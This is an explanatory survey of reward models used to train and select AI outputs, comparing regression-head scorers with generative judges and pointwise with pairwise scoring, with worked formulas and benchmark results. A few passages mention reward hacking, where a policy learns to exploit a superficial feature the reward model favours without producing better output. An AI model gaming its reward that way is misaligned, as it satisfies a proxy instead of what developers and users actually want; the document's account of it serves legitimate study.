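# Generative and regression-head reward models, and pointwise and pairwise scoring of AI outputs

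## What a reward model does, and the three choices in its design

A reward model is a machine-learning model that judges the outputs of another AI model. It takes a prompt and a response, such as an answer or an image, and returns a judgement of the response's quality, usually a number. Developers use these judgements to train AI systems, to pick the best of several candidate outputs and to sort data. They build most current reward models by adapting a pretrained language model, or a vision-language model that handles images as well as text. This starting model is called the backbone. The model being judged is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Reward models are sometimes called verifiers, evaluators, judges or preference models. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, also counts fixed rules as reward models, but it mostly covers trained models.

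Some tasks do not need a trained judge, because a program can run unit tests on generated code or check the final answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checkers depend on problems with an accessible correct answer, and that many give only a single verdict at the end of a long chain of reasoning, which does not show which step went wrong. These programs also cannot judge whether a letter of condolence has the right tone or a retouched photograph looks natural.

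Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) grew out of hard-to-specify goals like these, according to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The basic recipe has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the language model by sampling its outputs and scoring them with the reward model. People supply the standard of judgement once, in the training data, and the reward model applies it to far more outputs than people could read. Lambert stresses that the reward model is still a proxy for what people want, and a language model optimised too hard against it can drift from the real goal.

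### Four uses

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n, in which the policy generates n outputs to a prompt and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This leaves the policy unchanged. In *PaTaRM*, for example, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) drew eight answers per prompt from a language model and kept the one their reward model ranked highest.

In reinforcement learning the policy changes. It generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. One widely used algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy generates a group of G outputs to one prompt, and the reward model gives them the scores r₁ to r_G. GRPO then computes an "advantage" for each output, a number that sets how strongly training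 pushes the policy towards that output or away from it:

advantage of output i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If four outputs score 2, 4, 4 and 6, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the last output more likely and the first less likely. Older algorithms use a second learned model, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, explains that GRPO doesn't need a critic because it uses the group's own scores as the baseline.

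Developers can also use a reward model to prepare data for DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a policy directly on pairs of outputs marked preferred and rejected. The reward model scores several outputs for the same prompt, and developers pair a high-scoring one with a low-scoring one. DPO then needs no reward model during training.

The fourth use is filtering. Developers set one threshold for a whole dataset and discard every output that scores below it. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes loops in which a model generates solutions, a reward model filters them, and the remaining solutions become training data for the next round. Filtering requires scores to be comparable across prompts, but best-of-n does not, because it only compares outputs for the same prompt.

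### Three separate choices

The designer of a reward model chooses what labels to train it on, what input it receives when it judges, and how to get a judgement out of it. Many papers use one word for two of these choices, so an example helps to separate them. The prompt asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Answer A recommends six minutes and then cold water. Answer B recommends twelve minutes, which gives a hard yolk.

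Training labels are either ratings or comparisons. A person who rates might give answer A a 5 and answer B a 2 on a five-point scale. Marking an answer correct or incorrect is also a rating, with two levels. A person who compares records only that A is better. Comparisons suit human raters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that someone who can't say whether an answer merits 7.3 or 8.1 may still choose confidently between two answers. Developers can turn ratings into comparisons, since 5 is higher than 2, but they can't recover the ratings from a comparison.

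The next choice is how many outputs the model receives at once when judging. A pointwise judge receives one, and a pairwise judge receives two. The training labels don't determine this choice, because a model trained on comparisons may judge either way after training.

The last choice is the readout, which is how the model produces a score or verdict from the backbone. A language model normally ends in a layer that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers can replace that layer with a regression head, a small layer that maps the backbone's final hidden state, its internal representation of the text, to one or more numbers. Or they can keep the original layer and take the judgement from tokens, which makes the model a generative reward model. Papers call models with a head "scalar", "discriminative" or "regressive", more or less interchangeably.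 *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) divides generative reward models into those whose score is the probability of a token such as "yes" and those that write out a critique. Hybrid models write a critique first and then produce a number through a head.

Input and readout together give four arrangements, and each handles the egg question differently (the numbers are illustrative):

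- **One output, regression head.** The model receives the prompt and answer A and returns 1.9. In a separate run it receives the prompt and answer B and returns 0.9.
- **One output, generated tokens.** The model receives the prompt and answer A and writes that the timing is right, then a score of 8. In a separate run it writes that B's timing gives a hard yolk, then a score of 3.
- **Two outputs, regression head.** The model receives the prompt and both answers and returns a single number for the pair, say 1.4, where a positive number favours the answer in first place.
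- **Two outputs, generated tokens.** The model receives the same input as in the previous case and writes "A", perhaps after a paragraph that weighs the two answers.

Ratings and comparisons can each train any of the four types of model, though the labels sometimes have to be converted first. If the labels are ratings, a one-output model learns to reproduce the 5 and the 2, either through a regression head or as written text, and a two-output model learns to pick the output with the higher rating. If the labels are comparisons, a two-output model learns to pick A, and a one-output model learns to score A above B.

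The least obvious case is a model that learns from comparisons and then writes a score for one answer at a time, such as the one Jian and colleagues built. During training, it writes several evaluations of the preferred answer and, separately, several of the rejected one. An evaluation of the preferred answer earns a reward when its score is above the rejected answer's average score, and an evaluation of the rejected answer earns one when its score is below the preferred answer's average. Nobody has to supply a rating, and the model never receives both answers together.

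The table places this design beside five better-known ones. PairRM is a ranking model that Jiang, Ren and Lin released in 2023.

| Design | Training labels | Input when judging | Readout | Result for the egg question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | Comparisons | One output | Regression head | 1.9 for A and 0.9 for B, in separate runs |
| Rating regression | Ratings | One output | Regression head | 4.7 for A and 2.1 for B, as predicted ratings |
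| PairRM | Comparisons | Two outputs | Numeric score from a head | A number that favours A over B |
| Yes/no verifier | Correct or incorrect marks | One output | Probability of the token "yes" | 0.94 for A and 0.10 for B, in separate runs |
| Reasoning judge | Comparisons | Two outputs | Generated text | A written comparison, then "A" |
| PaTaRM, from Jian and colleagues | Comparisons | One output | Generated text | A critique and a score of 8 for A; a critique and a score of 3 for B |

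A further decision, independent of the other choices, is whether to judge an output as a whole or score each step of its reasoning. Researchers call the two kinds outcome and process reward models, and either can use a head or generated tokens.

### Trained on pairs, scoring one output at a time

The standard reward model in the first row learns from pairs and yet never has two outputs in its input. What connects the two facts is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If answers A and B have the scores s_A and s_B, the probability that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference between them:

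P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

In the egg example, the scores were 1.9 and 0.9, a gap of 1. The formula gives the higher-scored answer a 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, chance of winning. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. During training, the model scores each answer in a separate run, the two scores go into the formula, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the answer the rater chose more likely to win. After training, the model takes one prompt with one answer and returns one number, which is why Jian and colleagues class it as a pointwise scorer despite its paired training data.

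The same construction works outside language. *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a project on generated driving scenes, includes two models that learn which of two image crops of vehicles is better. One scores the crops separately and puts the difference between the scores through the logistic function, while the other processes both crops together.

A production system at Meta shows the same division in text. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team started two preference models from Llama 3.1 70B and trained both on comparisons between replies. The pointwise model scores each reply separately. The pairwise model takes two replies at once and returns a number that indicates which is better, so "pairwise" here describes the input, not the training data. During training, the better reply was randomly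 placed first or second. The team used the pointwise scores to guide reinforcement learning, and used both models to estimate win rates when it evaluated new versions of the chat model.

Elsewhere the same word describes the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to train a scorer on numerical ratings. With the egg ratings of 5 and 2, the pointwise method would fit the two ratings themselves, while the pairwise method would fit the difference of 3. The finished scorer takes one answer at a time in both cases, so the comparison has no bearing on whether a judge should see two answers at once.

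Both senses can appear in one paper. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sorts earlier judges of generated images by whether they score one output or compare two. Its own training method has "pairwise" in its name because it uses pairs of images marked better and worse, but the trained model writes an evaluation and a score for one image at a time.

A third usage classifies models by the form of their result. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek, 2025) calls a model pointwise if it gives each response its own score. The paper's model, DeepSeek-GRM, is pointwise by this definition, although it can take several responses in a single input and write about all of them before scoring each one. The standard reward model is also pointwise by this definition, but it scores each response without access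 to the others.

A result that "pairwise" beats "pointwise" is hard to interpret without knowing what the experiment varied. It may have changed the loss while keeping a single output as the model's input, or changed the input from one output to two while keeping the same comparison labels. A developer who accepts the first kind of result could train with a pairwise loss and still deploy a judge that scores each output alone.

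Claims about compute need the same check. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes pairwise comparison as widely adopted in RLHF, then counts the comparisons needed to rank n outputs two at a time, which is n(n − 1)/2, or 45 for ten outputs. Comparison labels are widely adopted, but the count of 45 applies to judges that take two outputs at once. A standard reward model is trained on comparison labels but scores each output separately, so it needs ten runs to score ten outputs.

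## The case for a regression head

A standard reward model can score an output in a single run of the backbone, because its regression head computes the score from the internal state that run produces. A judge that writes a critique must run the backbone again for every token it writes. Most of the arguments for the regression head, and several of those against it, follow from this difference.

### From text to a number

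The model receives the prompt and the output as one sequence of tokens. The backbone represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises these vectors layer by layer using the surrounding text. The vectors that leave the last layer are the final hidden states. In most language models a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the last token's hidden state is the only one that can reflect the whole prompt and the whole output. The head multiplies this hidden state h by a weight vector w of the same length and adds a constant b:

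score = w · h + b

The dot means that the head multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds up the products. The head is much smaller than the output layer it replaces. In Llama 3 8B, a hidden state has 4,096 entries, so the original output layer needs 4,096 weights for each of about 128,000 possible tokens, or roughly 525 million in total. A regression head needs only 4,096 weights and a constant.

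*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives the same formula for the value head, the output layer of the critic that GRPO omits. A value head estimates future reward partway through a response, while a reward head scores the finished response.

### What the two losses push on

For comparisons, the loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model. Let p be the probability that its formula gives to the rater's choice at the current scores:

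loss = −log p

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a score changes, and training moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss. Here the gradient is −(1 − p) for the preferred output's score and 1 − p for the rejected output's score. Training therefore pushes the two scores apart equally, and pushes hardest when the model has the order wrong. With the egg scores of 1.9 and 0.9, p is 0.73, so each gradient has a size of 0.27. If the scores were swapped, the size would be 0.73. The weight vector w moves in the direction of the preferred output's hidden state minus the rejected output's. The constant b has a gradient of zero because it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

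For ratings, the usual loss is the squared error between the score s and the rating z:

loss = (s − z)²

The gradient of the squared error is 2(s − z), which pulls each score towards its own label regardless of the other answer's score. If the model predicts 4.7 for an answer rated 5, the gradient is −0.6 and the score rises. If it predicts 5.4, the score falls, even if the answer already ranks first. The gradient is zero once the score matches the label, whereas the Bradley-Terry gradient shrinks as the gap between the two answers' scores widens but never reaches zero.

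Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, points out that training with the comparison loss may penalise a good response that narrowly lost in the same way as a very bad one, because each label records only which response won, not by how much.

Ties need a further change to the Bradley-Terry model. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a video judge called VideoReward with a version that adds a tie as a third outcome. At the setting they chose, two videos with equal scores have a two-thirds chance of tying, and each has a one-sixth chance of winning. The ordinary loss often produced large score gaps between videos that raters considered equal, while the version with ties kept most of those gaps near zero.

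In *SoliReward*, another study of video judges, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) object that two bad videos may not be equally bad. Their raters mark each video pass or fail, and their loss treats a pair as a tie only when both videos pass. This pulls the scores of acceptable videos together. Under the ordinary loss, one acceptable video can score far above another because of a superficial feature, and a policy can learn to reproduce that feature without making better videos, which is called reward hacking.

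### The advocates' case

Speed is the easiest advantage to measure. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model with an ordinary regression head took 39 milliseconds per response, timed on 256 examples run one at a time. Generating a 200-token critique would add about 200 more runs of the backbone, though each processes only one new token. The difference matters in reinforcement learning, where the reward model must score every output the policy generates.

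A regression head also gives a continuous score, so exact ties should be rare. Judges that write a whole number from 1 to 5 produce many ties. Lian and colleagues tested several such judges on whether generated videos matched their prompts, and one of them, LiFT, had a pairwise accuracy of 1.75%. Random guessing would get about half of the pairs right, so LiFT's low accuracy mostly reflects ties, which counted as errors.

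The training data are also simple because comparison labels need no written explanations. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), which combines a regression head with written reasoning, attributes the popularity of regression heads alone to this simplicity and to their efficiency.

Finally, reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, which a regression head outputs directly. *RRC* (2026), which otherwise favours generative reward models, notes that a trained head can serve as the scoring function without modification. Lian and colleagues describe a method for image and video generation that uses the head's score as the training loss and passes gradients from the reward model back into the generator. This requires a score that changes smoothly with the image, which a written verdict does not provide.

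*PosterReward* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of judges for poster design, makes the strongest claim, calling a head that scores one image at a time the optimal solution for reinforcement learning on images. It argues that the alternatives are worse because written scores depend on costly ratings that carry the raters' biases, token-probability scores depend on categories people defined in advance, and comparing many images two at a time takes too much computation.

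### From InstructGPT to Skywork-Reward-V2

The design came out of early work on RLHF at OpenAI. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model with a single numeric output on human comparisons of summaries. Ouyang and colleagues used the same approach in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Lai and colleagues describe how InstructGPT's regression head later spread to models that judge images and video. Many earlier image judges measured the similarity between an image and its prompt with CLIP, which represents both as vectors in a shared space.

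Later models kept the regression head but changed the training. NVIDIA's *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences* presents a 70-billion-parameter model that combines rating regression with the Bradley-Terry loss. NVIDIA then used it as the reward model for reinforcement learning.

Skywork-Reward-V2, released in 2025, is a strong recent example. Skywork claims in the model card that the series beats both other Bradley-Terry models and generative ones at much smaller sizes. Wang and colleagues' results support this claim for the models in their table. An 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 averages 76.9 over six scores from five public benchmarks, compared with 68.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 67.7 for GPT-4o and 65.6 for the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM.

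These are the only three generative judges in the table, and none is recent. The models also differ in training data, so the head alone does not explain the lead. Skywork's 2024 model, which has 8 billion parameters and the same kind of head as the newer version, averages 64.8. The newer version has a different backbone and different training data, and its average is 12 points higher.

### Several scores for one output

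An ordinary head gives each output one score. A multi-attribute head gives a separate score for each quality that raters scored, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, and is trained to minimize the sum of the squared errors. The developer then has to combine the scores, for example with fixed weights. ArmoRM, released in 2024, instead uses a gating network, a small added network that sets the weights for each case. For the egg question, weights of 0.8 on correctness and 0.2 on clarity would turn scores of 5 and 3 into a total of 4.6.

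Dorka describes how ArmoRM's training uses both ratings and comparisons. The developers first trained the model on ratings to score each attribute. They then froze the attribute outputs and trained the gate on comparisons, with the Bradley-Terry loss, to determine how much weight each attribute gets.

### A distribution in place of a number

Raters may also disagree about a single quality. If half of them give an answer a 1 and the other half a 5, squared error is lowest at a prediction of 3, a rating that nobody gave. Dorka's quantile reward model (QRM) instead predicts points along the whole spread of ratings. For the 90th percentile, its loss penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the prediction settles where about 90% of the ratings lie below it. Each attribute has one small linear layer per percentile on top of a frozen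 backbone. A gate that receives only the prompt then mixes the attributes' distributions into one.

On RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses, QRM scored 91.2 and ArmoRM 90.8, both with Llama 3 8B as the base model. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model on the same base scored 83.6. Most of the improvement therefore came with the multi-attribute approach, which also adds ratings to the training data. QRM's distribution added only 0.4 points.

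The distribution is also useful in reinforcement learning. Dorka replaced the average reward with a formula that weighs low values more heavily, so that an answer everyone rates 3 scores higher than one that half the raters rate 1 and the other half rate 5. The resulting policy produced fewer extremely negative responses than one trained on the average.

Wang and colleagues argue that these heads still restrict the form their predictions can take. A fixed grid of percentiles can give inconsistent results, such as a 60th percentile below the 50th, and a head that predicts a bell curve can't represent two opposed camps. Their paper of 30 September 2026 uses a diffusion head instead. Like many image generators, it starts from random noise and removes it in steps, but it produces a set of 19 attribute scores.

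Training adds a known amount of noise to the ratings and teaches a small network to predict that noise from the noisy ratings and the backbone's hidden state. To score a response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps to produce one possible set of scores. The model repeats this 32 times and averages the results. The head has about 12 million parameters, compared with 7.5 billion in the frozen backbone, and the whole process takes 1.6 times as long as an ordinary head.

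Human ratings show the disagreement that motivates this design. In a dataset where several people rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4, the ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of responses. The diffusion head produced separate peaks for 63% of the responses whose ratings included both low and high values, but also for 38% of those on which raters differed by at most one point, so a second peak is weak evidence that people disagree.

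### How well matched was the diffusion comparison?

Wang and colleagues present their main result as a comparison of models that differ only in the head. Their model averages 66.2 on the six benchmark scores, against 62.3 for ArmoRM and 64.1 for QRM. The table also includes FsfairX, the backbone's original single-score head, and a column that leaves out RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.

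| Head | Backbone | Average of six scores | Average without RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 19 attributes | FsfairX | 66.2 | 63.9 |
| ArmoRM, 19 attributes with a gate | FsfairX | 62.3 | 61.9 |
| FsfairX, original single score | FsfairX | 64.3 | 63.1 |
| QRM, percentiles with a gate | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1 | 64.7 |

The comparison with QRM is not matched. According to Dorka's model card, the version in the table uses a Skywork reward model as its backbone and trains its gate on Skywork's comparisons. QRM also scores higher than the diffusion head when RMB is excluded.

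ArmoRM is the closer match, since Wang and colleagues trained the diffusion model on ArmoRM's corpus of 569,000 rated samples and used the same backbone. But ArmoRM combines its attributes with a gate trained on comparisons, while the diffusion model takes a plain average. The size of the diffusion model's lead is also uncertain, because Skywork's model card lists different results for ArmoRM on three of the six tests. Those results would raise ArmoRM's average to about 63.6 and cut the lead from 3.9 points to 2.7.

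The team chose the diffusion head's settings on RewardBench v2, one of the five benchmarks. That should have favoured the new head, yet ArmoRM still scores higher there, 66.5 to 65.6. Random sampling does not explain the diffusion head's overall lead, because ten repeated evaluations averaged 65.9 with little variation. But all ten used the same trained model, so they do not show how much the result would vary with retraining.

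The diffusion head scores 1.9 points higher than FsfairX's original head, or 0.8 points higher without RMB. The original head was trained on different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the head either, but it suggests that a more elaborate head adds little accuracy. The distribution helps more when the judge can abstain. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1% when the team set aside the 30% of RMB helpfulness comparisons with the most uncertain verdicts.

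### Taking a score from a vision-language model

Designers of image and video judges must also decide where in the backbone to take the hidden state from. The simplest method is the one used for text, a linear head on the last token. Another is to insert special tokens into the input, one for each quality being scored, and apply the head to their hidden states.

VideoReward scores a video's visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt, using a separate special token for each. When all three scores come from the last token, that token's hidden state mixes information from the video and the prompt, so the same video can get a different visual-quality score when it comes with a different prompt. To fix this, Liu, Liu and colleagues put the video first, followed by the visual-quality and motion-quality tokens, then the prompt, and finally the token for the match between video and prompt.

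The two quality tokens come after the video but before the prompt, and a token can draw only on what precedes it, so changing the prompt cannot affect their scores. The drawback is that a video can score lower for grain even when the prompt asks for grainy old film footage. All three tokens share one linear layer, so the method adds almost no parameters. The team also tested comparisons against ratings as training labels, and comparisons produced the more accurate judge.

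SoliReward uses hidden states from several layers of the backbone. Lian and colleagues reason that the last layer alone may miss some of what a judge needs, from small visual defects to the overall meaning of a scene. SoliReward combines the layers with attention, in which a query vector determines each token's weight in an average. A learned query first gathers information from one chosen layer, the result becomes the query for the next chosen layer, and so on. A separate query gathers information from the last layer, and the head turns the sum of the two results into a score.

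The team compared this design with simpler ones on InternVL3 backbones. The table gives accuracy on videos from generators not in the training data.

| Where the score comes from | Physical plausibility and deformity | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, linear head | 78.7% | 31.9% |
| Special token, linear head | 73.6% | 58.4% |
| Attention over several layers | 80.1% | 60.3% |

Regression heads do not always avoid ties, as the 31.9% result shows. In that test, the linear head's scores collapsed into a few clusters, so many good and bad videos received the same score. Scoring by the probability of the token "yes" failed in much the same way. A head can produce any number, but training may still leave it with only a few values. The attention design avoided this problem, but it also adds trainable layers, so some of its advantage may come from the extra capacity.

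### Objections and replies

A common complaint is that a bare score gives no reasons. Lai and colleagues, who favour heads, accept that existing models have this fault. Multi-attribute heads partly address it, since a developer learns more from a low score for correctness than from a low total. *reward-lens* (2026) describes another approach, a software library for studying the network's internals. Because the score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, researchers can estimate how much different parts of the network raised or lowered the score. This helps specialists find out what a model rewards, but it does not give a user an argument to check.

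Critics also object that using a regression head means discarding the layer that lets a language model write. *RRC* argues that generative reward models make full use of the text generation that language models were designed for. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* adds that heads depend on large sets of comparisons and handle judgements with many dimensions poorly, which can limit their performance in new domains. Advocates can reply that the model keeps its backbone, which holds most of what it has learned. Skywork-Reward-V2's results show that a head trained on good data can perform well across varied tests, but not that it needs as little data as a generative judge.

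Continuous scores have critics as well. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that many popular reward models give different scores to equally good responses. GRPO can magnify these differences because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Four equally good answers with scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.01 and 2.02 get the same advantages as answers with scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6. The paper proposes keeping the trained model and grouping its scores into discrete levels, which are found with Monte Carlo dropout, a method that runs the model repeatedly with random parts switched off. Policies trained on the grouped scores were better and showed less reward hacking.

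The last objection is that a head gains little from extra computation. An ordinary head returns the same score every time it runs, while a generative judge can write a longer analysis or vote over several attempts. Wang and colleagues reply that their diffusion head improves with more samples, scoring 56.5 on RewardBench v2 with one sample and 65.6 with 32. But ArmoRM scores 66.5 in a single run, so the extra samples mostly average away noise that the sampling itself introduced.

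In PosterReward, Lai and colleagues have one vision-language model write an analysis of the poster. Another receives the poster, the prompt and the analysis, and produces a score through a two-layer head. The analysis provides reasons and a way to use more computation, but it makes scoring slower than a single run, so the team also offers a version without it for cases where speed matters. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* switches between the head and written reasoning case by case, using the head more often for easy comparisons and written reasoning more often for complex ones.

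## The case for generated judgements

A generative reward model keeps the output layer that a regression head replaces. That layer gives every token in the vocabulary a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of token t = e^(logit of t) / sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

Developers can take a score straight from these probabilities or let the model write an analysis first. A score taken straight from the probabilities is close to what a regression head computes. Advocates base most of their case on the analysis, because writing it lets the model check a piece of work before judging it.

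### Scores from token probabilities

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) give a language model a mathematics problem, a proposed solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" They fine-tune it to continue with "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. The score is the probability of "Yes", so two solutions that would both get a "Yes" can have different scores, say 0.94 and 0.71.

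Other projects have applied this method beyond mathematics. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) adds a reference answer to the input and uses the verifier's confidence as the reward in reinforcement learning across a range of subjects. In *VL-GenRM*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2025) ask a vision-language model a similar yes/no question about responses to images.

For a rating scale, the model can give an expected score, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a judge gives the digits 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for one answer:

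0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1

For another answer the probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the expected score is 4.3. A judge that printed its most likely digit would give both answers a 4.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the accuracy of a judge's most likely score token with that of its expected score. They prompted four language models to judge responses from two benchmarks, and the expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Ties explain much of the difference. When Llama 3.1 8B scored RewardBench responses one at a time from 1 to 9, without reasoning, the most likely scores tied in 35% of comparisons. In those cases, the expected score picked the better response 69% of the time. Extending the scale to 99 points still left 24% of Llama's comparisons tied, and it raised GPT-4o's tie rate from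 17% to 20%.

When a judge compares two outputs and answers "A" or "B", the probability of "A" measures how strongly it prefers the first output. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) also uses this design to score a single output. The language model writes a reference response, the judge compares the output with it once in each order, and the score is the average probability that the output wins. *Think-RM* (2025) describes a judge that answers with a nonzero whole number from −3 to 3, which indicates both which output is better and by how much.

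### A "yes" is nearly a regression head

Without written reasoning, the verdict depends on one hidden state h, the one at the last token of the question. The output layer has a weight vector for each token in the vocabulary, and in a standard language model the logit of a token is the product of its weight vector and h. "Yes" and "no" have the same denominator in the softmax, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other. The logarithm of that ratio, called the log-odds, is then

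log(p_yes / p_no) = w_yes · h − w_no · h = (w_yes − w_no) · h

This is the formula for a regression head, with w_yes − w_no as the weight vector and no added constant. In the egg example, the yes/no verifier gave answer A 0.94 and answer B 0.10. If "no" has all the remaining probability, the log-odds are 2.75 and −2.20, and a head with these weights would return the same numbers.

The head-based verifier that Zhang and colleagues use for comparison is similar to a generative one. Its score is the logit of one special token, passed through the logistic function, so the head is one more row of the output layer.

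The two designs differ in where the weights come from. Developers usually start a new head from random values, so its scores mean nothing until it is trained. The vector w_yes − w_no comes from pretraining, where the model learned when "yes" or "no" is the likely continuation of a text. The model can therefore judge outputs before it has seen any labels, and a developer can change what it judges by changing the question. Fine-tuning adjusts the backbone in both designs, so this advantage should matter less as the training data grow. Zhang and colleagues found that their verifier without reasoning did about as well as the head-based one, or slightly better.

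The derivation does not extend to expected scores. An average over several digits is not a linear function of h, and it can't go above the highest digit or below the lowest.

### "A" or "B" as a Bradley-Terry loss

Wang, Gan and colleagues found a second link, between the training losses. Let d be the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B", and let σ be the logistic function. If the model chooses only between the two letters, the softmax gives "A" a probability of σ(d). For a pair in which A is the better output, the next-token loss is therefore −log σ(d), which is the Bradley-Terry loss with the two logits in place of the two scores.

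GRAM's training also uses label smoothing, a technique that aims for slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. With a smoothing factor ε, the target is 1 − ε for the correct letter and ε for the wrong one:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d)

The logistic function has the property that log σ(−d) = log σ(d) − d. Substituting this gives

loss = −log σ(d) + ε × d

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss again. The second is a regularisation term, a penalty that grows with the gap in favour of the correct letter. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap widens, but the smoothed loss is lowest where σ(d) = 1 − ε. At GRAM's setting of ε = 0.1, this is a probability of 90%, or a gap of about 2.2, and training pulls the logits back together if the gap grows beyond that.

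The shared loss does not make GRAM equivalent to a standard reward model, because GRAM computes both logits from an input that contains both outputs. The logit of "A" can change when the second output changes, so it is not a score for the first output alone. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, consider this dependence an advantage, because the model can represent preferences without assuming that every output has a single underlying score.

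Because they kept the output layer, Wang, Gan and colleagues could also add a training stage that needs no preference labels. In this stage, the model learns to write two responses to each prompt, which teaches it how responses relate to prompts and to each other. It then learns to choose between responses. They report that GRAM generalises better than head-based models trained on the same comparisons, though the extra stage is only one of several differences between GRAM and those models.

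### What written reasoning adds

Both derivations assume that the verdict comes directly from the input. When the model writes an analysis first, the hidden state that produces the verdict also depends on that analysis. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next one, so the model can work out an intermediate result and use it in a later step.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which reasoning changes the verdict. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and pays $10 for Netflix. He also adds Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying them together. The proposed solution treats $10 as the price of the pair, which gives a discounted price of $8 and a total saving of $42. A head-based verifier scored this solution at 0.999. The generative verifier calculated that the two services cost $16, and its average probability of "Yes" was 0.0015. Zhang and colleagues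 chose the case as an illustration, so it does not show how often reasoning catches such errors.

Reasoning also lets the judge set out criteria that fit the request. Mahan and colleagues describe a user who asks for two species that live in the ocean. One answer reads "Dolphin and shark", while the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. An untrained judge applied a general list of qualities, including depth and level of detail, and chose the longer answer. After training, the judge wrote that the user had asked for two species and chose the shorter one.

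Finally, a developer can run a generative judge several times on the same input and average the scores or take the majority verdict. The model samples its tokens according to their probabilities, so repeated runs produce different analyses, and the judge may catch an error in one run that it misses in another.

### Two early designs

Judges that write analyses need good examples to train on, and two projects from 2024 obtained them in different ways. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write analyses of solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. They gave it a reference solution to each problem, which made errors easier to find, and then removed the analyses with wrong verdicts. Removing those alone would not have been a strict enough filter, because guessing gets a yes/no question right half the time. The verifiers they trained, built on Google's smaller Gemma models, were never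 given the reference solutions.

These verifiers judge one solution at a time. They write an analysis and then give a probability of "Yes". The final score is the average of this probability over 32 analyses. They were also trained to write correct solutions, with the same next-token loss. Training on solutions made them better at verification, although too much of it made them worse.

Zhang and colleagues had the verifiers choose among Gemini's solutions to problems harder than those in the training data. In abstract algebra, Gemini alone solved 37.9% of the problems. Choosing with a head-based verifier raised this to 50%, and choosing with the generative verifier raised it to 53.5%. Most of the improvement thus came from using a verifier of either kind. Both verifiers chose among the same solutions, but the generative verifier also had the written analyses to learn from and 32 attempts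 at each judgement.

Mahan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to judge pairs of outputs, using training examples it wrote itself. The model wrote an analysis and a verdict for each pair in UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons. Fine-tuning on the analyses that reached the correct verdict did not improve its accuracy, which was 67.4% on held-out pairs, compared with 67.75% before training. They then used DPO, with analyses that led to correct verdicts as the preferred examples and analyses that led to wrong ones as the rejected examples. This raised accuracy to 73.9%, so the judge evidently needed to learn from its wrong analyses as well.

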